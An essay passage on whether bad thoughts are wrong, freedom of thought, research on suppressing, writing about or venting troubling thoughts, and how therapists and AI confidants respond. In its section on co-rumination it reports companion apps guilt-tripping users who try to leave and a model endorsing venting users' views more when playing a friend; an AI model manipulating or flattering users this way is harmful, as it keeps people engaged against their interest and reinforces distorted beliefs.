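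The two worlds may show that the second survivor's pleasure is bad, but they don't show that he has broken a duty. Sher could prefer the first world too, since he accepts that thoughts can reflect badly on people. Smuts also admits that he hasn't explained why enjoying fictional suffering seems so much less bad than enjoying real suffering.

Smuts thinks it is worse to enjoy imagining doing evil than to enjoy imagining it as an observer, and that people who imagine themselves doing it are more likely to want it to happen. On this view, a daydream in which the manager chokes on an olive is less troubling than one in which the former employee strangles him.

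Other philosophers ask whether the person endorses what they imagine. Director holds that it is wrong to endorse an evil idea but not merely to have it in mind, and he cites John Corvino's paper "Naughty Fantasies" as defending a similar view. By Director's standard, a novelist who pictures a murder to write about it does nothing wrong. Brandon Cooke argues that imagining something as part of a fiction never amounts to endorsing it, and so is not open to moral criticism. Bartel and Cremaldi (2017) argue against him in *'It's Just a Story'*, using pornography as their main example. Even if Cooke is right, his defence applies more clearly to a reader of thrillers than to the former employee, whose imagined victim is a real man.

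Another worry is that enjoying such scenes will make a person worse. Smuts thinks the habit probably does corrupt people, but he treats this as largely an empirical question and leaves it aside.

### Can a belief wrong the person it is about?

Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never expresses it or acts on it. They call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief. In their best-known example, a recovering alcoholic comes home sober from a party where someone spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and concludes he has been drinking. He may feel she owes him an apology for what she believes, even if she says nothing.

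Shim and Liao give the example of a belief based on a racial stereotype, which can wrong the person it is about by failing to respect them as an individual who makes their own choices. On this view, if the robbery victim assumes from her new neighbour's ethnicity that he is a thief, she wrongs him even if she greets him politely.

Critics reply that beliefs should follow the evidence. The wife did smell wine, and it seems odd that she could wrong her husband by drawing a reasonable conclusion. If he has a complaint, it may be about her lack of trust or a question she failed to ask. Sher adds that people who rule out beliefs on moral grounds may cut themselves off from knowledge.

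One answer, known as moral encroachment, is that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On one version, a person needs more evidence for a belief that would be seriously unjust if it were false. On that version, the wife should have looked for another explanation before making up her mind.

The robbery victim's belief goes far beyond her evidence, so it fails by either standard. Swenson points out that moral objections to irrational beliefs are easy to accept, since the ordinary rules of evidence already forbid such beliefs. The critics would say that she has reasoned badly, while Basu and Schroeder would add that she may also have wronged people who did nothing to her.

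Stear and Zheng, in *Imagination and Oppression*, ask a similar question about mental images that harm nobody. According to Shim and Liao, they answer that an image can wrong people if it fits a pattern of oppression in a particular society. This could apply to the robbery victim if she keeps picturing men of that group as criminals and her society already treats them that way. It wouldn't apply to the mother's image, which carries no insulting belief about her daughter.

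### Bad thoughts, blame, criticism and punishment

Much of the disagreement about bad thoughts comes from treating four questions as one: whether the thought is bad, whether the person is to blame for it, whether other people may criticise it, and whether anyone may punish it. Adams keeps them fairly separate, and his examples show why knowing that a thought is bad doesn't answer the other three questions.

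A four-year-old may hate her new brother and wish him dead. The wish is bad, but she is too young to understand it, so it would be unfair to blame her. Some philosophers would say that adults, too, can have bad thoughts without deserving blame. Lawrence Blum holds that we may think poorly of someone for racist feelings but shouldn't blame them, because the feelings aren't voluntary. Adams replies that thinking poorly of someone in this way is already a kind of blame.

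Even if someone is to blame, it may be wrong to tell them so. Adams says this can depend on the critic's stake in the matter, the critic's relationship to the person and whether the person has invited correction. He also thinks it is cruel to keep reproaching people who already reproach themselves and are trying hard to change. People can also criticise a thought, for example as bad reasoning, without blaming the person who has it.

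Punishing someone for a thought needs more justification than blaming them for it. Adams is willing to blame people for many things they never chose, yet he says no state, university or club should punish someone solely for an emotion, attitude or belief. He admits he isn't sure why. One possible reason is that a government that could punish thoughts would also need the power to find out what they are.

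### Freedom of thought as a right

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should have absolute freedom of opinion and feeling on every subject. He thought social pressure threatened this freedom, as did the law. But he still wanted people to challenge each other's opinions. If a man is making a mistake that affects only himself, Mill thought, others may reason or plead with him but may not force him to change.

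International law now protects this freedom. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers distinguish the inner forum, where a person holds thoughts and beliefs, from the outer forum, where the person acts on them. A government may restrict the outward practice of a religion or belief when necessary for certain purposes, such as public safety, but it may not restrict the inner forum at all, even in a national emergency.

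For a long time this protection seemed to need little enforcement. The US Supreme Court justice Frank Murphy wrote in 1942 that freedom to think is absolute by its nature, because even the most tyrannical government can't control the workings of the mind. His argument is less reassuring when people type their thoughts into a device. In *Freedom of thought is under threat*, published in The Conversation, the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones says technology and politics may have made this right newly important.

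In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right to freedom of thought has four parts. No one should be made to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them or have them altered by improper means, and governments should create conditions in which people can think freely.

The right doesn't make every thought morally acceptable. The robbery victim can have an absolute legal right to her belief and still be wrong to hold it. A friend who argues with her doesn't violate that right. Human rights treaties mainly bind governments, so a company that closes her account hasn't necessarily violated it, though the question is more serious if the company sends her messages to the police.

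### Is a message to a machine thought or speech?

This matters because the law protects speech less strongly than thought. Under Article 19 of the same treaty, governments may restrict expression to protect national security or other people's reputations, for example.

The simpler answer is that typed words are speech, because the user chooses to write them and sends them to a company whose staff may read them. Sher's argument doesn't clearly cover them, because he defends only thoughts that stay private. Courts accept diaries as evidence, and a diary is usually more private than a chat on a commercial service.

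The other answer is that typing can be part of thinking, since many people find out what they believe by writing it down. McCarthy-Jones, whose book on freedom of thought is the subject of Nautilus' *Who Controls Your Thoughts*, has argued that the right to freedom of thought should cover some outward activities, such as keeping a diary or searching the internet, when they are part of how a person thinks. Sher describes private thought as a conversation with oneself, and says that caution spoils it just as it spoils conversation with others. The robbery victim may be having that kind of conversation when she asks whether she is right. If she had to defend every sentence as a public statement, she might never come to doubt what she wrote.

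The argument that her messages are thought is stronger as a reason for restraint than as a description of current law. A listener can treat them as unfinished thinking even if a court would treat them as speech, which is also protected.

### What a listener should do on each view

None of these views gives a listener a reason to reproach the mother. Sher would say she has broken no rule, and Director would say the thought was outside her control. To fault her, Adams would have to find something bad that she favors, but the image horrifies her. The listener can tell her that having the image isn't a moral failing.

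The views diverge over the former employee. If Sher is right, a listener can ask whether he is in danger of acting but has no grounds for telling him that fantasising is wrong. Swenson would have the listener ask where the habit is leading. Cherry's distinction makes it important to find out whether he wants his manager dead. Smuts would say that there is something bad about the pleasure itself, even if the employee doesn't want the manager dead. A listener who agrees with Smuts could still decide that saying so would be unkind or useless.

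Even Sher would allow a listener to tell the robbery victim that her belief is false and unsupported. Adams would add that it is a moral fault, though one that calls for mercy after what happened to her. She has also invited an answer by asking whether she is right. If Basu and Schroeder are right, her belief already wrongs the people she despises, who aren't there to object. The listener then has to consider them too, because agreeing with her would wrong them again, even if it might comfort her.

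## Does voicing a bad thought weaken it or strengthen it?

The former employee might feel relieved after describing his fantasies to an assistant, or he might dwell on them more. People say that bottled-up feelings eventually explode, but also that talking about a grudge keeps it alive. Psychologists have run experiments on suppressing thoughts, writing about painful experiences and venting anger, and the results don't all agree.

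### Keeping a thought in

Thought suppression means deliberately trying to keep a thought out of one's mind. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to spend five minutes saying aloud whatever came into their heads. Half had to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. They still thought of it more than once a minute. When they were then asked to think about the bear for five minutes, they reported about 22 thoughts of it on average, compared with about 16 for students who began with the thinking task. Psychologists call this increase after suppression the rebound effect.

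Wegner's explanation was that someone avoiding a thought looks for something else to think about, which takes effort, while constantly checking that the thought hasn't come back, which takes almost none. The checking keeps the thought easy to recall, so it returns when the effort lapses.

The effect may be stronger for upsetting thoughts than for neutral ones, such as white bears. In *Suppression of Negative and Neutral Thoughts*, people who suppressed a personal worry then had it nearly three times as often, while thoughts about white bears declined throughout the experiment. If the mother's image is like those worries, she would do better to tell someone about it than to suppress it.

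Later research makes this less certain. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) pooled 31 studies and found an average rebound of 0.19 standard deviations (d = 0.19), which is usually considered small. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results from small studies, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Hardly any studies had looked for a rebound more than ten minutes after the suppression ended.

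They also found that suppression works quite well while people are doing it, if they have nothing else to attend to. People trying not to have a thought had it far less than people concentrating on it (d = -1.38). But when researchers gave them a second task, such as memorising a number, the suppressors had the thought more (d = 0.34). Suppression may therefore backfire for the mother, who gets the image while carrying a baby on the stairs. She is probably also short of sleep, which makes suppression harder, according to research that Niczyporuk (2025) reviews in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*.

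Mamat and Anderson (2023) challenge Wegner most directly, in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*. During the Covid pandemic, they asked 120 adults in 16 countries to list events they feared, events they hoped for and neutral everyday events, with a reminder word for each. Over three days, 61 of the adults practised suppressing some of their fears. They looked at a reminder word for four seconds while stopping themselves from imagining the event, and did this 36 times for each fear. The other 59 did the same with neutral events.

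Only one of the 120 participants remembered more details of the suppressed events after the training than before. Of the 61 who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid afterwards, but almost as many, five, found their unsuppressed fears more vivid. This group also improved more in overall mental health than the other group and was 57% less likely to become more depressed. Three months later its members were still less depressed than at the start, though the overall difference between the groups had disappeared. People who were more anxious at the start kept more of the benefit.

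The results may conflict partly because the two tasks differ. A student who has to avoid white bears must remember what to avoid, which brings the bear to mind. Mamat and Anderson's participants only had to stop a thought when a reminder appeared. Niczyporuk concludes that healthy people can often suppress thoughts, but that people with OCD or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) may be better off not trying if the thoughts keep returning. In Mamat and Anderson's study, people with probable PTSD who suppressed their fears also improved, but there were only 11 of them. Those fears were about the future, so the study can't show what would happen if someone suppressed a violent fantasy they enjoy.

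An assistant therefore shouldn't tell the mother that pushing the image away is bound to make it worse. It also shouldn't tell her to try harder, since she has already said she can't make it stop.

### Writing it down

In 1986, Pennebaker and Beall asked 46 students to write for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. Some wrote about trivial subjects and others about the most traumatic experiences of their lives. The students who described both what had happened and how they felt about it were more upset immediately after writing but visited the student health centre less often over the next six months. Psychologists now call this exercise expressive writing.

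Hundreds of researchers have tried it since, with modest results. Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies found an average correlation of 0.075 between disclosure and better outcomes. That is roughly equivalent to 54% of the people who wrote about their troubles doing better than average, compared with 46% of those who didn't. The benefit tended to be larger when people wrote in private, for at least 15 minutes at a time and in at least three sessions.

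A private late-night chat with an AI has some of these features, but the AI replies, unlike a diary. Also, most of the participants wrote about things that had happened to them, not about people they wanted to hurt.

Timing may also matter, especially for the robbery victim. In the 1980s, emergency services began using Critical Incident Stress Debriefing, in which people talk through a traumatic event and their reactions soon afterwards. It resembles therapies that work for established PTSD, but Niczyporuk reports that studies found it ineffective or even harmful, and that the World Health Organization doesn't recommend it. If the victim wrote to the assistant an hour after the robbery, pressing her for every detail might not help her.

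### Venting anger

Catharsis is the idea that people can release anger by expressing it. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) tested this idea. According to a summary by Florida Tech, 600 students each wrote an essay about abortion, which a supposed partner with the opposite opinion then marked harshly. Some students hit a punching bag while thinking about the partner, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a control group didn't hit anything. All of them could then blast the partner with loud noise.

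The students who thought about their critic were the angriest and gave the most aggressive blasts, while the control group was the least aggressive. Bushman concluded that doing nothing worked better than venting. Both punching groups got the same exercise, so the difference between them must have come from what they thought about. That makes the result more relevant to the former employee, who may never have hit anything but often thinks about his manager.

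*Psychological Self-Help* objects that hitting a bag while fuming at someone is hardly what therapists mean by catharsis. The objection is fair and also applies to the largest review of the subject. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by a fairly large amount (g = -0.63, where g is an effect size similar to d). Activities that raise the heart rate, such as jogging or hitting a bag, made almost no difference on average (g = -0.02). The review is good evidence against rage rooms, but it doesn't cover people who explain to someone why they are angry.

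### Why the same story can help or hurt

Kjærvik and Bushman base their review on Schachter and Singer's old theory that an emotion consists of bodily arousal, such as a pounding heart, and the label a person gives that arousal based on how they understand the situation. A man whose heart is pounding because a colleague ignored him may be furious if he thinks it was a snub, but not if he learns that the colleague is going deaf.

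On this theory, a conversation could reduce anger by calming the person down or by changing how they understand what happened. But if the former employee describes his manager's death in more and more detail, he may stay worked up and learn nothing new.

Putting an experience into words may itself help people understand it. Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof (2006) asked people to spend 15 minutes a day for three days writing about their worst experience, talking about it into a tape recorder, or just thinking about it. Those who wrote or talked later reported better well-being than those who only thought. This is probably because each sentence has to follow from the one before, so people have to put events in order and say what caused what, whereas someone who is only thinking can keep replaying the worst moment.

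The effect of voicing a thought also depends on how the listener replies. In an experiment by Nils and Rimé (2012), people watched a distressing film and then discussed it with someone who either sympathised or helped them to see it differently. Sympathy made them feel less alone, but only seeing the film differently reduced their distress when they returned to it later. This could explain why people so often believe that venting works, since the company makes them feel better even if what upset them troubles them just as much the next day.

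### Going over it again with a friend

Co-rumination is when two people repeatedly discuss the same problem, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. Rose introduced the term in a 2002 study of schoolchildren, in which those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. When Rose and two colleagues followed 813 children for six months, co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both sexes and, among the girls, worsening symptoms. This wasn't an experiment, so some other difference between the children might explain the results. Still, they suggest that a conversation can strengthen a relationship while making the person having it feel worse.

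A friend eventually gets bored, needs to sleep or mentions a problem of their own, but an AI confidant will discuss the manager at three in the morning, as patiently the fortieth time as the first. Some companies also make it harder to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty, when they tried to say goodbye.

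How much an assistant resembles a co-ruminating friend depends partly on the role it plays. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They used two other models to rate how much each reply soothed the writer, reframed the situation or endorsed the writer's view of it.

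The model's replies were more soothing when it played a friend or a therapist. But the friend endorsed the writer's view more than the model did by default (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed it slightly less, while the therapist endorsed it less and reframed it more. The model also endorsed people's views more when they were venting than when they wanted advice. The endorsement was usually calm in tone, which may be why ordinary readers noticed only 60% of the instances that two clinically trained raters had agreed on. The ordinary readers found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and didn't measure how they affected the people who received them, so the risk of co-rumination is an inference from the wording.

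### Coming to believe what you say

People also tend to adjust what they say to suit their listener and then to believe it, which psychologists call the "saying is believing" effect. In 1978, Higgins and Rholes asked students to read a description of a man whose behaviour could seem good or bad, and then to describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students described him more kindly to a listener who liked him, and their own memories and opinions of him later shifted in the same direction. Students who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a description showed no such shift.

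The effect of voicing a bad thought seems to depend on whether the speaker trusts the listener's view of things. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) found that German students adjusted their descriptions for both a German and a Turkish listener, but only the German listener affected what they later remembered.

The robbery victim could be open to this effect. Suppose she writes that "those people" frighten her, and the assistant replies that her reaction makes complete sense. She may feel that it shares her view of them and put things more strongly in her next message. After an hour she might remember her own exaggerations as facts, without ever having been insincere. The experiments used human listeners. She may not care what a machine thinks of anyone, but many people treat an assistant as a friend.

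The same effect could also help her. If the assistant takes her fear seriously but talks about the robber as one man, she may start to describe him that way too.

### Experiments with machines

Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen. Participants who believed a computer controlled her were less afraid to disclose things, cared less about making a good impression and showed more sadness than those who believed a person controlled her. By 2022, another study had found that people felt support and closeness after such a conversation, as Manis reports in *Talking with a virtual human might help to reduce negative emotions*. These results help to explain why people confide in machines, but they don't show whether confiding a thought weakens or strengthens it.

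In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people to describe a frustrating experience with another person, once to a chatbot and once in a written journal, a week apart. According to a summary by SMU, a university in Singapore, the chats lasted 10 minutes and used Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. Anger, fear and frustration fell more after the chat than after the writing. Sadness and stress didn't differ between the two, and participants didn't feel that they had more support in their lives.

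A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether it matters who people think is listening. Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, had 279 people vent to a chatbot, but led some of them to believe it was a person. Stress and loneliness fell by a similar amount in both groups, and both felt more supported. However, everyone vented, so some of the improvement might have come from the passing of time.

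People who confide in an assistant have usually chosen to do so, and that may affect how much it helps. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared human listeners with chatbots instructed to listen with empathy, and found that the chatbots had an advantage only for people who had chosen them. Nobody knows yet what produces the relief. According to the review *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), it could be the validation, the advice on coping, the user's own motivation or something else.

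Evidence about longer use is more mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports an experiment in which self-esteem fell among people who had regular friendly chats with an AI and rose among those who kept a journal, though other emotional outcomes didn't differ.

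Talking to a chatbot may affect loneliness differently over weeks than over minutes. In a study by Li and colleagues, summarised by Metko, a chatbot quickly improved people's mood, but contact with another person reduced loneliness more over time. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely in one respect but more anxious about dealing with people, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness.

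In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who spent more time with a chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't set how long people chatted, so some may have chatted more because they were already lonely.

These studies measured moods, loneliness and habits, so we can't tell from them whether the former employee would think about his manager's death more or less often a week after describing it to an assistant.

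### What decides the direction

Of the things that might make talking useful, gaining a new perspective has the best support. It reduced later distress in Nils and Rimé's experiment, and Kjærvik and Bushman cite several meta-analyses in which cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question their interpretations, reduced anger. Assistants can offer new perspectives. In Chi and colleagues' study, each of the three kinds of reframing appeared in at least 68% of the replies.

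Repetition is harder to judge, because it is sometimes the treatment. In exposure therapy, patients with OCD or PTSD deliberately and repeatedly face the thoughts that frighten them until the fear fades. This works best with a trained therapist. Asking an assistant every night for reassurance that one isn't dangerous is quite different, and can keep OCD going. Exposure also offers little to the former employee, because he enjoys his fantasy and has no fear to get used to. Each retelling may just rehearse it. Whether his story changes is a better sign than how often he tells it. If he moves from how the manager dies to how he lost his job, and then to what he misses about it, he is probably making progress.

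Arousal matters most when someone is angry. The results for calming activities suggest that a furious person should slow down before going over the details. Typing for ten minutes is much less arousing than hitting a punching bag. That may be partly why anger fell in Hu's first experiment, while the students who hit a bag and thought about their critic ended up angrier than those who did nothing. But an assistant that matches a user's rage, or adds gory details to a fantasy, could make typing more arousing, and so more like hitting the bag.

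There is less evidence about how long these conversations should last. The sessions that helped people were short, at 15 minutes in Pennebaker and Beall's study and 10 in Hu's first experiment. The researchers also decided when they ended, whereas a chat with an assistant has no set end. None of these experiments compared a short conversation about a grievance with a long one, so an assistant has no tested time limit, but it can still notice when a long conversation has stopped adding anything new.

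## What do therapists do when a client says something abhorrent?

Therapists regularly hear violent daydreams and ugly opinions, so their methods are a reasonable place for an AI's designers to start. The best-known advice, from Carl Rogers, is to accept the client whatever they say, though he meant this more narrowly than people often assume.

### What Rogers meant by acceptance

In a 1957 paper, Rogers proposed six conditions that he thought were necessary and sufficient for a person to change in therapy, and he listed them again in *The Theory of Psychotherapy* (1959). The therapist and client must be in contact. The client must be vulnerable or anxious because of "incongruence", which means roughly that their picture of themselves doesn't match what they really feel. The therapist must be genuine in the relationship, feel unconditional positive regard for the client, and understand how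 things look from the client's point of view. The client must perceive this regard and understanding, at least minimally.

Rogers described unconditional positive regard as warm acceptance of every part of the client's experience, with no feeling of "I like you only if you are thus and so". The therapist accepts hateful or frightened feelings as readily as friendly ones, but can accept a feeling without agreeing with a claim or approving of an act. Rogers illustrated this in 1959 with a child who enjoys hitting his baby brother. The ideal parent tells the child that she loves him and understands how satisfying the hitting feels, but that she won't allow it because she is upset when the baby gets hurt.

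Rogers also had a theory of why acceptance makes people more honest. Children need their parents' affection and learn that some feelings put it at risk. A boy whose mother turns cold whenever he is angry may believe that he is only worth something when he isn't angry. Rogers called this a condition of worth. As an adult, he may tell himself he is tired when he is angry, because admitting to anger would threaten his opinion of himself. If a therapist stays warm when the anger shows, it becomes safer to admit, and he can start to look at what he is angry about. The acceptance has to be unconditional because a client who discovers which feelings the therapist dislikes will probably stop mentioning them.

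This gives a listener a practical reason not to recoil from the former employee. He says he would never hurt his manager. That may be true, but people also say this when they expect to be condemned. If he felt less need to defend himself, he might admit that he was once tempted.

### When the therapist is repelled

Rogers used "congruence" for a therapist's genuineness, meaning that the therapist is aware of what they feel and doesn't put on a front. Congruence seems to conflict with unconditional positive regard when a client says something disgusting, because a therapist who feels disgust but smiles warmly is putting on a front.

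Rogers wrote in 1957 that a therapist may feel afraid of a client, or too preoccupied to listen, and still be congruent if they admit it to themselves. They needn't announce every feeling, but they mustn't mislead the client about what they feel. If a feeling gets in the way of accepting or understanding the client, they may need to talk about it with the client, a colleague or a supervisor. Rogers also conceded in a footnote that completely unconditional regard exists only in theory. He thought effective therapists feel it at many moments, but at other times their regard is conditional.

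A therapist may know that a client disgusts them and still be unable to feel any warmth. Admitting the disgust keeps the therapist honest, but the client still doesn't get the acceptance that Rogers considered necessary. The therapist can look for something else in the client to accept, such as shame about the thought, or help the client find another therapist.

### How much acceptance helps

*Positive Regard and Psychotherapy Outcome* (Farber, Suzuki and Lynch, 2018) combined 64 studies of positive regard. Clients tended to do better when their therapists showed more of it, with a moderate effect size (d = 0.57). This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27, so differences in regard would account for roughly 7% of the variation in clients' outcomes.

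Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Clients who are already getting better may think more highly of their therapists, and therapists may feel more warmly towards clients who are easy to help. *Parsing the within- and between-therapist positive regard–outcome association in cognitive–behavioral therapy* (2025) tried to separate some of these possibilities in a study of 101 adults with generalised anxiety disorder and their 19 therapists. Clients who felt more regard early in treatment ended up less worried and distressed than other clients of the same therapist. But therapists whose clients felt more regard on average didn't get better results than other therapists.

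The study did not find that the warmest therapists did best, as they should have if warmth were simply a skill that heals people. Perhaps patients do better when they feel valued, which depends partly on the patient. With only nineteen therapists, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference between them.

### Motivational interviewing

Rogers's therapist accepts clients and lets them set the direction. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor is just as accepting but also guides the direction. The American psychologist William Miller developed the method in the 1980s after a surprising result, described in Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*. He had trained nine counsellors to deliver a behavioural treatment for problem drinking, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking predicted two-thirds of the variation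 in clients' drinking six months later, far more than the differences between the treatments he was comparing did.

Miller's guiding principle was that the client, not the counsellor, should make the arguments for change. Most people with a bad habit have mixed feelings about it. If the counsellor argues for one side, the client tends to defend the other and may become more attached to it. Miller and Rose connect this to the theory that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they hear themselves say. This theory resembles the "saying is believing" effect.

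Suppose a counsellor uses the method with the former employee, who has begun to feel that his daydreams take up too much time. She begins with an open question, one he can't answer with yes or no, and asks, "What do you get out of imagining it?" He says that for once he wins. She then offers a reflection, which restates what he said and may add a guess about what he means. "You never got to answer him back at work," she says. He agrees, and adds that he now lies awake until two in the morning doing it. Since he has raised the subject himself, she responds with another reflection, "It's keeping you awake," rather than a lecture about sleep. He says it is, and that he was half asleep at a job interview last week. She asks what he would rather be doing at that hour, then sums up what he has told her and asks what he wants to do about it.

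He has now given two reasons to spend less time on the fantasy without her suggesting any. She hasn't been neutral, though, because she chose to reflect the remark about his nights when she could have asked for more about winning.

Social Work Today describes a more even-handed version, in which a counsellor named Hendrickson asks drinkers to list the good and the not-so-good things about continuing to drink. In her experience, the not-so-good list is usually longer. But Miller later advised against this exercise for people who are still undecided, because listing the attractions of a habit can weaken their commitment to giving it up. It would be an odd exercise for the former employee, who could presumably list many things he enjoys about the fantasy.

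### Does confrontation backfire?

American addiction counsellors once commonly confronted clients about their drinking and their denials. To test this approach, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up in a confrontational style, the same check-up in a client-centred style, or a waiting list. In the confrontational style, counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance, while in the client-centred style they listened, reflected back what clients said and drew out the clients' own worries. Miller and Rose explain that the same counsellors delivered both styles, so the difference wasn't just one of personality.

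In a study of counselling for drinking, clients argued back much more when counsellors confronted them. With a gentler style, they gave about twice as many reasons for changing and showed half as much resistance. Yet the two styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell by 57% within six weeks across the study and stayed down for a year.

The study is famous for finding that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). This correlation may have arisen because counsellors confronted the heaviest or most stubborn drinkers most, rather than because confrontation does harm. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test of whether it does harm, and that comparison showed no difference in drinking.

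There is better evidence that confrontation causes resistance. In a 1985 study by Patterson and Forgatch, cited by Miller and Rose, therapists switched within a single session between directing clients and reflecting what they said. Clients resisted more when therapists directed them and less when therapists reflected. What clients say against changing also seems to matter for how they do later. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in India, cites two meta-analyses in which such talk predicted worse outcomes. Talk in favour of change didn't reliably predict better ones.

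That fits poorly with Miller's original theory that people change by hearing themselves argue for change. The theory may only need refining. When the linguist Paul Amrhein analysed recordings of sessions, he found that the desires and reasons clients expressed for giving up drugs didn't directly predict whether they did, but growing commitment did, especially near the end of a session. Alternatively, the gentle style may work mostly by giving people nothing to argue against.

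A 2003 review by Miller and colleagues identified 12 controlled trials of confrontation as a treatment and found it ineffective in all of them. Miller is not a neutral judge, since he developed motivational interviewing, a competing approach. Motivational interviewing has a better but mixed record. In Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of a treatment based on it did about as well as 12 sessions of either of two other treatments. But Miller and Rose list trials in which it made no difference, including some for smoking, eating disorders and drug use.

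Listening may not be enough unless the therapist also steers the client. ISSUP's *Is Reflective Listening All That's Needed?* reports that only two alcohol studies have tested this by removing the directive parts of motivational interviewing and keeping the empathy. In one, a New Zealand trial by Sellman and colleagues (2001), 43% of clients who received the full treatment later drank heavily, compared with 63% of those who only had a good listener and 65% of those who had no further counselling. In the other, a small American trial by Morgenstern and colleagues (2012), drinking fell by a similar amount with or without the directive parts.

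Nearly all of this research is about addiction, and a drinker in treatment usually has some wish to drink less. The robbery victim has a belief rather than a habit, and she may not see it as a problem. The results are a good reason not to berate her. But they don't show that a calm answer to her question would backfire, because the counsellors in these studies pressed people who hadn't asked for their opinion.

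### Clients who voice racist views

Therapists have less research to guide them when a client says something racist. *Addressing Clients' Racism and Racial Prejudice in Individual Psychotherapy* (Bartoli and Pyati, 2009) observed that the profession had no clear guidelines for responding. Therapists can let the remark pass, explore it or challenge it.

Letting the remark pass respects the client's reasons for coming. A man who wants help with panic attacks hasn't agreed to have his politics corrected, and the American Counseling Association's code of ethics tells counsellors not to impose their own values on clients. A challenge in the first session could also drive him away before he gets any help. But he may take silence for agreement. If the therapist belongs to the group he has insulted, staying silent is also hard on the therapist, and it may be difficult to reconcile with congruence,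 which means being genuine with the client.

Exploring means asking why the client made the remark. Bartoli and Pyati treat racist comments as having clinical meanings that differ from client to client. One client may be repeating what his father said, another may be testing whether the therapist will reject him, and the robbery victim may be expressing fear. This approach fits well with Rogers's and often reveals something useful. But a therapist who treats every racist remark as really about something else can also use exploring to avoid saying that the remark is false or that it hurts people.

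Drustrup, in *White Therapists Addressing Racism in Psychotherapy* (2020), argues that white therapists have an ethical responsibility to address racism when white clients express it. Other people have to live with the client's prejudices, and the client may be worse off too if he is frightened of many of his neighbours. But a client who is challenged may feel attacked and defend the view more strongly, as the drinkers did. He may also learn to keep it to himself, and then the therapist can't help him with it.

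A therapist can challenge a belief without condemning the person who holds it. Cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for PTSD, addresses beliefs that clients have overgeneralized from a trauma, such as "no man can be trusted". The therapist asks what evidence supports the belief, what the belief leaves out, and whether the client is treating one event as typical. With the robbery victim, the therapist might ask how many people from that ethnic group she has dealt with and how many of them robbed her. She would examine her belief as part of getting over the robbery, and the therapist wouldn't have to call her a racist.

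This approach seems the most promising for her because it addresses both the fear and the falsehood. But the evidence for it is the treatment's success with trauma. The literature on clients' racism consists mostly of case examples and ethical argument, and no trial seems to have compared ignoring, exploring and challenging such remarks.

### ELIZA, the first machine in the therapist's chair

People have been confiding in imitation therapists since 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program whose most famous script imitated a Rogerian therapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a Rogerian therapist can plausibly know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question.

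ELIZA would have treated a confession of murder the same way as a complaint about the weather, because it worked by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's sentence. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found the words "you" and "me", took whatever was between them and put it into a ready-made question, "What makes you think I hate you?" When it found no keyword, it could return to something the user had said earlier or use a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

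Even so, people became attached to it. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists were also enthusiastic. Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested in 1966 that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour.

This appalled Weizenbaum. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers shouldn't do some jobs, whether or not they can. "Respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems," he wrote. He thought a psychiatrist who believed a program like his could do the work must already see therapy as little more than following rules.

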